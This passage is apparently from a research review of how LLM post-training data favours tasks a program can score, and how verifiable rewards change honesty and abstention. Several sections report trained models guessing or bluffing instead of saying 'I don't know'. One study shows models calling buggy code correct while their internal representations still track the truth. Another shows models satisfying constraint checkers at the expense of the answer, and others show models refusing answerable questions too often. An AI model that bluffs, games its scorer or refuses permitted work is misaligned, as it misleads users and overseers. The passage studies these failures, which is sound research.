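| Mathematics | 38% | 10% | 29% |
| Code | 30% | 12% | 22% |
| Instruction constraints | 16% | 11% | 29% |
| Safety | 4% | 6% | none |
| Everything else | 13% | 61% | 20% |

Preference tuning has by far the broadest mix of tasks. Its pairs set a large model's answer against a very small model's, so a pair about grief takes about as much work to make as a pair about algebra. The three kinds of task that a program can mark make up a third of the data, compared with 80% in reinforcement learning. This difference would be expected if the effort of scoring limits which tasks are included.

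This evidence is weaker than it looks because the stages also had different purposes, and the developers chose the preference mix by results. They tried the three prompt mixes that had done best in experiments for Olmo 3 Instruct and kept the one that performed best.

Supervised fine-tuning fits the prediction less well. Imitation needs no score, yet 83% of the examples are mathematics, code or instruction constraints. Part of the reason is that the largest mathematics set contains up to 16 different solutions to the same problem. But the developers also used automatic checks to select the data before training. They had other models write the answers, then kept only code that passed its tests and replies that met their constraints. Automatic checks make it possible to produce good examples in bulk without paying anyone to read them. Someone who knows medicine would have to read each reply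 to the daughter's question about her father's low haemoglobin.

The closest thing to that question in Olmo's training is CoCoNot, a part of the safety data made up of requests that a model should not simply comply with, some because they are dangerous and others because they are incomplete or have no knowable answer. It supplies 10,227 of the fine-tuning examples and 927 of the preference pairs, just under 0.5% of each. Reinforcement learning has no safety dataset, although the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score rose slightly during that stage.

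Preference data from other developers is similarly broad. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public collections of preference pairs, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to sort each prompt into one of 12 task categories. One collection contains only code. In the other four, the largest category is information seeking (requests for explanations, summaries and facts), which accounts for 51% of HelpSteer, 49% of UltraFeedback, 38% of TuluDPO and 37% of ORPO. Mathematics comes next overall, with 29% of ORPO and 17% of TuluDPO. Editing, role-play, brainstorming and planning make up 2 to 6% each.

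When the training signal is a comparison between two answers, the data therefore looks more like the requests for advice and information that people mostly make. However, when Djuhera and colleagues rescored the pairs with a separate reward model, its scores matched the recorded preference in only 70 to 80% of cases for the four general collections. Agreement was higher for code, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to spot. The data can therefore include behaviours that are hard to score but provide a less reliable signal for them.

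### How instruction-following shrank to what a program can test

Following instructions can mean using a gentle tone, explaining something so that a child could follow it, or skipping what the user already knows. In the reinforcement-learning mixes above, the category consists mostly of requirements on word counts, keywords and formatting. This focus goes back to a benchmark from 2023.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wanted a test that anyone could repeat and get the same result. Human graders were slow and expensive, and language-model judges could be wrong. An instruction such as "write with a funny tone" had no clear standard. They therefore limited their benchmark, IFEval, to what they called verifiable instructions. They listed 25 types, including these:

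- use at least, around or at most a given number of words
- include a keyword a given number of times
- use no commas
- answer entirely in capital letters
- end with a postscript

Zhou and colleagues chose instruction types that they thought were either easy to verify or common in real use, and wrote 541 prompts around them. Even these simple checks can go wrong. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, a plain text comparison counts it as a failure. They added a looser score that ignores such formatting, but it sometimes passes answers that break the rule.

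Developers soon began training models on the 25 types of constraint in the IFEval test. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers most often improved their scores by generating training data for following such constraints, and that Nvidia built some of its data from IFEval's own list. By mid-2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. To test whether the skill was general, Pyatkin and colleagues created IFBench, which has 58 new constraints, such as writing two statements for every question in a response. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it, so their skill was largely limited to IFEval's 25 types.

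The new benchmark was harder, but it still contained only constraints that a program can check. Pyatkin and colleagues gathered constraints that people had tried on chatbots, wrote others themselves, and then kept only those that were easy to pair with a short Python checking function. In a footnote, they acknowledge that users' constraints are not always simple to verify in software, and that evaluations of this kind stick to the ones that are, "for ease of iteration and improvement". This is unusually direct evidence that developers select tasks for ease of scoring.

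They also published 29 constraints for training. *LIFT* (2026) notes in a comparison of such benchmarks that this training set uses the checkers themselves as rewards. Ettinger and colleagues then drew on both the IFEval list and the 29 new types for all 30,186 instruction prompts in Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning.

Nvidia did much the same for its Nemotron-Cascade models (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The team kept the best 40,000 of 56,000 synthetic prompts that used IFEval's constraint types. They made 60,000 more by attaching IFEval constraints to prompts from a log of chatbot conversations, and they added the data from Pyatkin and colleagues. The first stage of this training concentrated on IFEval's constraint types and the second on the newer types. Both *Olmo 3* and *Nemotron-Cascade* reported IFEval scores as a measure of instruction-following.

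The checkers also don't measure most of what makes a reply good. Wang, Lee and colleagues give the example of a badly written summary that earns the full reward because it stays within the requested 300 words. In early trials, this kind of training made the model's answers worse by human standards. For their reasoning model, they changed the reward so that an answer scores 0 if it breaks any constraint, and 1 plus a reward model's quality score between 0 and 1 if it meets them all. Pyatkin and colleagues saw a related problem with a request for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice. Models trained on the checkers tended to follow the word rule at the expense of the recipe, while many other models favoured the recipe over the rule.

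Some developers have gone beyond what code can check. The training set in *VerIF* (2025) includes constraints on content and style, and a language model judges those that a program cannot. Chang and colleagues combined 14,000 prompts whose constraints a program can check with 13,000 conversations averaging six turns. In one of their examples, a judge checks that the model does not recommend shellfish to a user who mentioned an allergy in her first message. This is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by following instructions. *LIFT* also describes benchmarks that measure richer behaviour than IFEval, but these were written by hand and released without training data. A developer who wants thousands of prompts with scorers will find ones that set word counts much easier to get.

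### Agent benchmarks and real jobs

If benchmarks turn into training data, their coverage matters. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) examines 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks in a setting such as a web browser. It compares the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks with O*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations and the activities they involve.

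To save money, the study used a sample of tasks. For each large benchmark, it drew tasks until new ones stopped adding new kinds of work, which left 10,288 tasks in all. GPT-5 was given each task description with the lists of occupations and skills, and was asked to pick every entry that applied. It found a valid match among the occupations for 91.2% of tasks and among the skills for 95.5%. Two people then checked 90 examples, and their agreement with the model was about 90% for both lists.

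The largest group by far was computer and mathematical work, mainly programming. That field employs 7.6% of American workers. Benchmarks for software agents can't be expected to cover physical work, so the researchers also had a language model label each occupation's tasks as digital or physical. By this measure, management work is 88% digital but accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3%, and architecture and engineering are 71% digital and account for 0.7%.

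Benchmarks also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each skill is weighted by its importance in each job. They rarely test dealing with other people, though it matters in most jobs.

With a labelling error rate of around 10%, the exact figure for law is unreliable, since a few dozen mislabelled tasks could double or halve it. The broad finding that the collection is dominated by programming is much more reliable, because errors on that scale could not account for the imbalance. The number of tasks is also a poor guide to breadth. GDPval has only 220 tasks but includes work from 48% of the job families, while SWE-bench, which consists of software repairs, has 2,294 tasks from 13%.

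Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the imbalance to "methodological convenience". In their view, researchers favour fields where a task is easy to state in words and success is easy to verify. Their data rules out fairly well two other explanations, that benchmarks follow the number of workers in a field or the money paid to them. It does not test convenience itself, which would require rating how easily each field's tasks can be verified, then checking whether the ratings predict the number of benchmark tasks among fields that are equally digital and equally well paid.

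Other explanations would also account for the focus on programming. The people who build benchmarks are mostly programmers, and they know what a realistic programming task looks like. Programmers also bought AI tools early and willingly, and total wages in a field are a poor guide to how much its members will pay for an agent this year. The researchers point out that software can do work in many other fields, so progress in programming may have wider benefits than the 7.6% figure implies.

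### Scoring cost against the other explanations

Published recipes suggest that developers consider a task because it is easy to score, but decide whether to keep it based on training results. Multiple-choice questions are among the easiest tasks to score, since the program compares a single letter. Kojic and colleagues still cut them to 9% of one mix and 4% of the other, because too many had harmed instruction-following. Ettinger and colleagues built verifiers for puzzles and for answer length, but left them out after finding that training on them did not help on later tests. Both decisions are what we would expect if developers chose tasks by how much they expected the training to improve performance on other tasks.

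However, those results come mostly from benchmarks that a program can mark. When Ettinger and colleagues chose the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 Think, they added up to 100,000 examples of one category at a time to a small base mix and measured the effect. They published results for nine benchmarks, none of which measures safety. Eight have answers that a program can check, and the ninth is a chat test judged by a language model. Adding safety data raised the chat score from 19 to 33 and left most of the other scores about the same. That gain was enough for some of the safety data to be kept, since the developers kept some of every dataset that helped on at least one test.

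Djuhera and colleagues also relied on benchmarks when they combined the best of their five collections into a new one. They made the range of tasks more diverse, but judged the result on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and checkable instructions, whose scores would hardly reflect better role-play or editing.

The supply of data also affects which tasks are included. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* reports that worked reasoning examples were more plentiful for mathematics and code than for tool use and other business applications, even though the company cared most about those applications. Developers also reuse one another's data heavily. JetBrains took its plain mathematics problems from Olmo 3's release and much of the rest from Nvidia's, and Amazon took some of its coding problems from Olmo 3. Because the similar mixes are not independent decisions, counting the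 models that favour mathematics exaggerates the evidence.

Supply and scoring cost are hard to separate, because a public dataset usually comes with its answer key or tests, which spare the next developer most of the expense that Barber and Denain's interviewees described. This probably makes open models a biased sample. A small team that relies on free data will favour tasks with free scorers, whereas a leading company can pay $2,000 for a single well-built task in law or finance. The largest companies' training mixes could be much broader than those of open models, but no public count can show whether they are.

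Developers try to remove prompts that nobody can solve, because a model learns nothing from them under a verifier and their answer keys are often wrong. Chang and colleagues dropped every reasoning problem on which a strong model never earned a reward. They also discarded conversations as probably unanswerable if the strong model could not satisfy the criteria in four attempts. To keep the trained model from refusing too often, they reduced the number of cases in which the right response was to decline. Each step is sensible on its own, but before training can reward abstention, together they reduce the number of prompts for which "I cannot tell from this" would be the best reply.

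The history of IFEval is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test. If ease of scoring matters, a new scorer should bring its task into training in bulk. Zhou and colleagues released IFEval's checkers in November 2023. Two years later, constraints that a program can check made up 29% of the reinforcement-learning prompts for Olmo 3 Think, and in 2026 they made up 19% for Mellum 2. People already wanted word limits and bullet points before 2023, and there is no obvious reason why demand for them would have risen so steeply. Zhou and colleagues excluded requests for a funny tone because nobody could define success exactly, and none of the four mixes yet has a dedicated dataset for such requests.

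## Training experiments: rewarding correct answers and losing "I don't know"

Counting the prompts in a training mix shows which behaviours it leaves out, but not how training changes those behaviours. To find that out, researchers train a model with a reward they wrote themselves and test it before and after. They have done this most often for abstention, which a program can detect by looking for the words "I don't know".

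### When a guess pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep inventing answers because most tests reward guessing. When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, as they did when a verifier scored the daughter's question, guessing always pays. Now suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. For a model with a chance $p$ of being right, answering is then worth, on average,

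$$p - c(1-p)$$

This is below zero whenever $p < c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of 1, a model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, if it is less than 75% sure. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) If "iron deficiency" has a one-in-four chance of being the correct explanation for the father's tiredness, any penalty above a third of a point makes "I cannot tell from this" the better reply to his daughter.

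OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost every question, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The gpt-5-thinking-mini model abstained on 52% of the questions, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. O4-mini ranks higher on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, but deducting even a twentieth of a point for each error would reverse the order.

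Most leaderboards count only right answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions may still lead it to score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up claims. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that new tests of honesty will help much while the main benchmarks stay as they are. They would rather add penalties for wrong answers to the existing benchmarks and state the confidence threshold in each question, much as some school exams announce negative marking.

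Scoring does not explain every false answer. Kalai and colleagues also show that models make things up before any post-training. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They attribute the failure of later training to remove this habit to right-or-wrong marking. The scoring arithmetic also describes an ideal test-taker, and only an experiment can show that training pushes real models the same way.

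### Refusals before and after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained each of four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 40,007 competition mathematics problems. A model received 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

The researchers needed unanswerable problems for the test, so they had OpenAI's o3-mini model alter solvable ones by removing a condition, making one vague or adding a contradiction. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers that average 35 7/17. The numbers must run from 1 to 69, and the erased one is 7. The altered version omits that the numbers start from 1. After standard training, a model assumed that there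 were 18 numbers and answered 37. Both 37 and 7 fit the average, so the altered problem has no single answer.

Refusals fell for all four models on three sets of unanswerable questions: damaged competition problems, simpler word problems, and factual questions such as where all the aliens live. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Most of the other refusal rates ended at 0 or 1%.

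The training set contained no unanswerable problems, so training never directly penalized refusing them. The models had learned on solvable problems that "I don't know" never earned a point, and they carried this over to problems where it was the right reply. In the terms used earlier, this is harmful spillover. Task selection contributed to it because the problem set left out every case that called for abstention, and proxy error contributed because an honest "I don't know" on a hard problem scored no better than a wrong answer.

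Released models show a similar pattern. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. In one, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but does not mention the dog's weight. Abstention was on average 24% lower in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they were built from. It also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answers.

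Both of those reasoning models learned by imitating worked solutions from stronger models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a reward. Kirichenko and colleagues came closer to isolating it with Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Post-training as a whole made the model abstain more, except on questions that lacked necessary details, like the daughter's. The last stage, RLVR, reduced abstention. These results depend on a small language-model judge that agreed with human labels 88% of the time, and all the models date from 2024 and 2025.

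A more recent experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond question answering. For *LegoEnv*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built thousands of simulated office tasks, such as paying the invoices that a manager has approved. They fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on attempts that a verifier judged successful. The models' scores on a separate test of office work rose from 3% to 23% and from 16% to 32%. But on a test of declining to use a tool when the request does not call for one, their scores fell from 83% to 75% and from 85% to 79%.

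Jiang and colleagues point out that every training task required at least one change to the records, so "nothing rewards declining". This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by adding tasks in which the right action was to do nothing. When they trained a third, stronger model by reinforcement learning with the same verifiers, its score for declining hardly changed (79.7% before, 79.4% after). It also improved much less on office work, by under three points.

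### Adding questions with no answer

If models stop saying "I don't know" because training never rewards it, rewarding it should bring it back. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with damaged ones and gave 1 point for "I don't know" on those, but still 0 on solvable problems. Each cell below gives the result of standard training, then the result with the replacement, in percent.

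| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal of unanswerable questions** | | | | |
| Word problems | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 79 | 0 → 4 |
| Factual questions | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 1 → 70 | 16 → 35 |
| Damaged competition problems | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 75 | 0 → 1 |
| **Accuracy on solvable problems** | | | | |
| GSM8K | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 83 → 79 | 80 → 80 |
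| MATH-500 | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 43 → 40 | 70 → 70 |
| OlympiadBench | 25 → 23 | 25 → 23 | 11 → 9 | 23 → 22 |
| Minerva | 24 → 22 | 23 → 19 | 17 → 19 | 17 → 17 |
| AMC 23 | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 15 → 12 | 57 → 47 |

Three of the models went from almost never refusing to refusing most of the time. Accuracy fell by at most five points on the first four mathematics tests and by three to ten on AMC 23, which has only 40 problems. The training included no factual questions, yet the models also refused those more often. Part of that rise could be indiscriminate caution, since Shi and colleagues did not test whether the models still answered factual questions that have answers.

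The smallest model barely changed when damaged problems made up 10% of its training data, but at 30% it refused about 90% of unanswerable questions, with no clear loss of accuracy. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies the model produces, so rewarding "I don't know" has almost no effect if that reply almost never appears among the sampled replies.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained IBM's Granite model, which has 2 billion parameters, with a reward of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and −0.25 for abstaining. Under this scheme, a very unsure model would have scored better by abstaining. But on open-ended mathematics, Granite wrote "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its replies before training and in none afterwards.

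They then taught the model to abstain by imitation before starting reinforcement learning, using examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". When trained with a score of −0.5 for abstaining, this model abstained on 39% of the problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong. The model that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong. Abstaining therefore lost about four right answers for every wrong one it avoided.

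A bare "I don't know" would also be a poor reply to the daughter, who needs to learn which tests would help. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to explain what was missing as well as to abstain. About 30% of the training questions had no answer. On those questions, the model earned 0.3 points for abstaining and another 0.7 for a correct explanation. For example, if a problem asks for $x^2+y$ but never defines $y$, the model has to say that $y$ is undefined. A small language model compared each explanation with a reference. On answerable questions, the model lost a point for saying "I don't know".

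They also trained versions without some of these ingredients, which shows what each one contributed:

| | Unanswerable: refuses | Unanswerable: explains what is missing | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refuses needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Full method | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| No unanswerable questions in reinforcement learning | 4.4% | 3.1% | 67.5% | 0.5% |
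| No penalty for needless refusal | 82.4% | 63.8% | 46.1% | 36.2% |

When trained without unanswerable questions, the model lost almost all its ability to refuse, even though an earlier round of imitation training had taught it to. Liang and colleagues say their full method preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the untrained model. But its accuracy was ten points lower than that of the version trained without unanswerable questions. Some of that gap came from lucky guesses by the other version. When the full model answered, it was right 72% of the time, against about 68% for the other version.

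### Scoring a stated confidence

Instead of abstaining, a model can answer and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 along with each answer, and gave it the reward

$$R = k - (q-k)^2$$

where $k$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right. If it claims to be certain, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of −0.2. If it says 40%, it earns 0.16 on average. The best policy is always to state the true probability $p$, which earns $p^2$ on average, so the model also gains by finding the answer most likely to be right.

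The squared term matters because under a logarithmic rule, another common way to score forecasts, the model could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it. That answer would score 0, while an honest answer with a 30% chance of being correct would average −0.31.

Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

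| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA itself, the ordinary reward reduced the calibration error, probably because the model had been far too confident and its accuracy rose towards its stated confidence. That confidence was still no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the other tests, accuracy hardly changed and calibration got worse. Adding the confidence term more than halved the calibration error on those tests. It required no new questions or human judgements, since the program compares the stated confidence with the same answer key.

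### Bluffing when a program can check only one verdict

An answer key can expose a wrong answer, but some claims are easy to make and very hard to check. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a model that has to say whether a short program is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must also name an input on which the program fails, which a checker can verify by running the program. If it answers "correct", tests can show that it is wrong but cannot prove it right. A reward based on tests therefore reinforces answering "correct" for a buggy program whenever the tests miss the bug.

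One of their programs is supposed to return the $n$th term of an arithmetic progression, $a+(n-1)d$, but the buggy version computes $a+(n-2)d$. With $a=1$, $n=5$ and $d=2$, it returns 7 instead of 9, so those inputs are a valid counterexample. Let the answer "correct" earn $b$ points, a valid counterexample $r$ points, and an invalid one nothing.

Suppose $b=0.5$ and $r=1$, and the model writes eight replies about this program. Four bluff by saying "correct". The other four say "buggy", and three of those give a valid counterexample. The average reward is 0.625. Each bluff earns 0.5 and the "buggy" replies average 0.75, so training makes the "buggy" replies more common. If $b$ is 0.8 instead, the overall average rises to 0.775. Each bluff is now above that average and the "buggy" replies, still averaging 0.75, are below it, so training teaches the model to call a broken program correct.

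In general, a bluff earns $b$ for certain and an attempt at a counterexample earns $r$ with probability $p$, so honesty should survive if

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

The ratio is 1.5 in the first case above and 0.94 in the second. Bottman and Oblomkov measured $p$ before training and then trained models at ratios above and below 1. They used two code models, an abstention task in school mathematics, and logic puzzles in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving honest verdicts in at most 20% of the cases that call for them. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, but runs with ratios well below 1 usually did.

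At ratios just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model could improve in time. The evidence comes from comparing the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random. The lottery gave rewards as often as the untrained model's attempts succeeded, so the two rewards were worth the same at the start. On the logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker became less honest and then recovered, ending with 68 to 85% honest verdicts, while every lottery run collapsed.

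The checker rewarded only valid attempts, and the success rate rose from 77% to about 86%, which raised the ratio above 1. The lottery gave better attempts no more reward than bad ones. In nine such pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checked runs stayed honest and two ended somewhere in between.

Runs with a ratio slightly above 1 also became less honest at first. The training set includes working programs, and as the model learns to call those "correct", it also calls buggy ones "correct" more often. At a ratio of 1.25, the code models nearly stopped reporting bugs before they began to recover. In one run without working programs, the model caught 92% of the buggy programs after ten steps, compared with 26% when the training set included working ones. But by step 30, it was also calling every working program buggy.

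Rewarding counterexamples too heavily had a similar effect. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from measurements on the starting models that problems would begin at a ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, both code models still recognised nearly 80% of working programs as correct, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%. Raising the reward for finding bugs can therefore train a model to report bugs that don't exist.

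In the logic puzzles, unlike in code, the model can prove either verdict. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only valid proofs, 90 to 99.5% of the verdicts stayed honest throughout training. The bluffing came from rewarding an unchecked claim, and it did not arise when the reward included a check for both verdicts.

These experiments are small, with models of at most 3.8 billion parameters trained for no more than 200 steps. Each code result comes from a single run, and the code results show only that the threshold lies between 0.95 and 2.

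### The price of "I don't know"

Rewarding abstention can create the opposite problem. The model gets a guaranteed reward for "I don't know" and a larger reward for an answer, but only if the answer is right. If the guaranteed reward is too large, the model abstains on questions it could answer correctly. In Bottman and Oblomkov's school mathematics task, the untrained model was right about 70% of the time when it answered. By the formula of Kalai and colleagues, a model with that accuracy should abstain when the penalty for an error exceeds $0.70/0.30$, or about 2.3. The model did stop answering when the penalty was well above 2.3, but it kept answering in a run where the penalty was only slightly above.

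Jha and colleagues' results on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams fit the same rule. They gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the score for "I don't know". These scores determine the confidence below which abstaining has a higher expected score than answering, shown in the second column.

| Score for "I don't know" | Abstain if less sure than | Granite (2B) abstains | Qwen3 (4B) abstains |
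|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Each question has four possible answers, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time, and abstaining for a score of −0.5 never has a higher expected score than guessing. Before training, Granite was right on about 48% of the questions it chose to answer. Once the threshold passed that level, Granite abstained on most questions and, as it rose further, on all of them. Qwen3 was right on about 71%, above every threshold in the table, and kept answering most questions. At the highest setting, its wrong answers fell from 27% to 10% of the total and its right answers from 65% to 48%. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but the contrast between the two models is too large to be chance.

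A score for abstaining that makes one model suitably cautious can make another abstain on almost every question. Training also makes models more accurate, so the right score can change during a run.

### Where the cheap score came from

Several findings suggest that the models still held information about which questions were answerable but had stopped reporting it. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to tell which logic puzzles had a proof. After ten training runs had ended in bluffing, the same classifier still ranked the two kinds of puzzle correctly in 92 to 99% of comparisons. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but fail to say when it is not. This would explain why fairly small changes to the reward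 or the data had such large effects, since the models did not have to learn from scratch how to recognise an unanswerable question.

The changes worked because someone had found an easy way to score abstention. Judging whether an arbitrary question has an answer can take an expert, but Shi and colleagues started from problems with known answers and had a model remove information needed to solve them. A program then only had to look for "I don't know". This supports the idea that ease of scoring shapes what models learn, and shows that a behaviour can become easy to score quite suddenly. Before these datasets existed, a developer who wanted to reward abstention in mathematics would have had to build one.

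The method still needs some checking. Two of the researchers reviewed 300 altered problems each from o3-mini and GPT-4o, and judged that about 87% of o3-mini's and 67% of GPT-4o's were unanswerable. The two reviewers agreed only moderately, even after discussing their differences. At o3-mini's rate, roughly one altered problem in eight can still be solved, and training rewards the model for giving up on it.

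Developers also won't necessarily use a scoring method just because it is cheap. Replacing a tenth of the training problems lowered the three Qwen models' scores on AMC 23 by seven to ten points. A company that competes on accuracy has a reason to leave out the replacement problems even if they are free, which is why Kalai and colleagues want to change the benchmarks first.

A developer could apply the same method to medical questions by taking a solved case and deleting the decisive test result. But the remaining details may still point strongly to one illness, so a doctor would have to decide whether "I cannot tell from this" had become the right reply. Someone would also have to list the tests to order next, so that a judge could score that part of the answer. Training on damaged mathematics problems might be enough by itself, given how far its effect spread to factual questions, but Shi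 and colleagues say its effect on clinical decisions still needs testing.

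## Training experiments: whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to other behaviour

Models that learned to decline damaged mathematics problems also began to decline factual questions, so training can change behaviour well outside the subject being scored. If training on tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics and code, also improved everything else, including advice and conversation, a training mix made up mostly of those tasks would do little harm. This would match the version of the teacher model in which the two kinds of work help each other.

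Researchers test whether gains carry over by training a model on one kind of task and measuring it on others. Some experiments have found large gains, some no change and some serious losses. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the starting model and the scoring.

### Five datasets, one at a time

In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) started from an open model with 120 billion parameters that had already been post-trained. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data. They trained five separate copies by reinforcement learning, each on one of the company's datasets, and compared every copy with the original on the same tests. The table gives some of the scores before and after training, in percent.

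| Training data | Scorer during training | Test similar to the training | Less similar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to software | Hidden tests | SWE-bench Pro V2: 86.9 → 92.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work): 63.9 → 70.3 |
| Single requests with many constraints | Judge with a rubric | ComplexConstraints: 27.3 → 35.5 | MultiChallenge (conversations): 58.3 → 66.6 |
| Office work with software tools | Judge with a rubric | HANDBOOK.md: 54.8 → 67.6 | AutomationBench (office tasks, different tools): 14.8 → 27.5 |
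| Reading charts, with tools | Judge with an expert's answer | Chartography: 39.4 → 50.6 | Chartography without tools: 15.9 → 16.1 |
| Questions about documents | Judge with a rubric | GDP.pdf: 10.4 → 24.2 | AutomationBench: 13.5 → 21.5 |

The constraints data contained no conversations, yet the score on MultiChallenge rose by 8.3 points. In one MultiChallenge conversation, a user says they have high blood pressure and want to lose weight. Later the user asks for a week of workouts to do with a friend, who has asthma and wants to gain muscle. All eight of the original model's plans ignored the user's goal of losing weight, while the trained copy passed five of eight attempts.

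The reward probably explains this. If a reply meets a share $c$ of the criteria, it earns $(c+0.5a)/1.5$, where $a$ is 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise. Meeting nine criteria out of ten earns 0.6, and meeting the tenth raises that to 1. Training therefore strongly favours replies that meet every criterion, which helps whether the requirements are in one long request or spread over several earlier messages.

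The document copy had never used office software in training, but it gained 8 points on AutomationBench because it more often looked up the data it needed instead of guessing. It also broke at least one rule in 40.0% of tasks, compared with 34.7% for the original model. The copy trained on office work, whose reward fell to zero or below whenever it changed something it should have left alone, broke rules less often than the original (32.5% against 37.3%). The habit of looking things up therefore carried over, but restraint improved only in the copy trained with a penalty for unwanted changes.

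Only the software dataset was scored by a program. A language-model judge scored the other four, so the gain in conversation came from training on judged requests and is little evidence of what training on mathematics or unit tests would do. Mehta and Chen tested each copy only within its own field, except for the document copy's run on AutomationBench, and they included no tests of honesty or safety.

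### The same mathematics, two training methods

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) took a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had received no post-training and trained it only on mathematics, using about 47,000 problems. One version learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions, and another by reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct final answer.

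| | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The version trained by reinforcement learning and the version trained by imitation both got much better at mathematics, but only the latter got worse at other skills. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 released reasoning models and found that those trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved their other skills more reliably than those trained by imitation.

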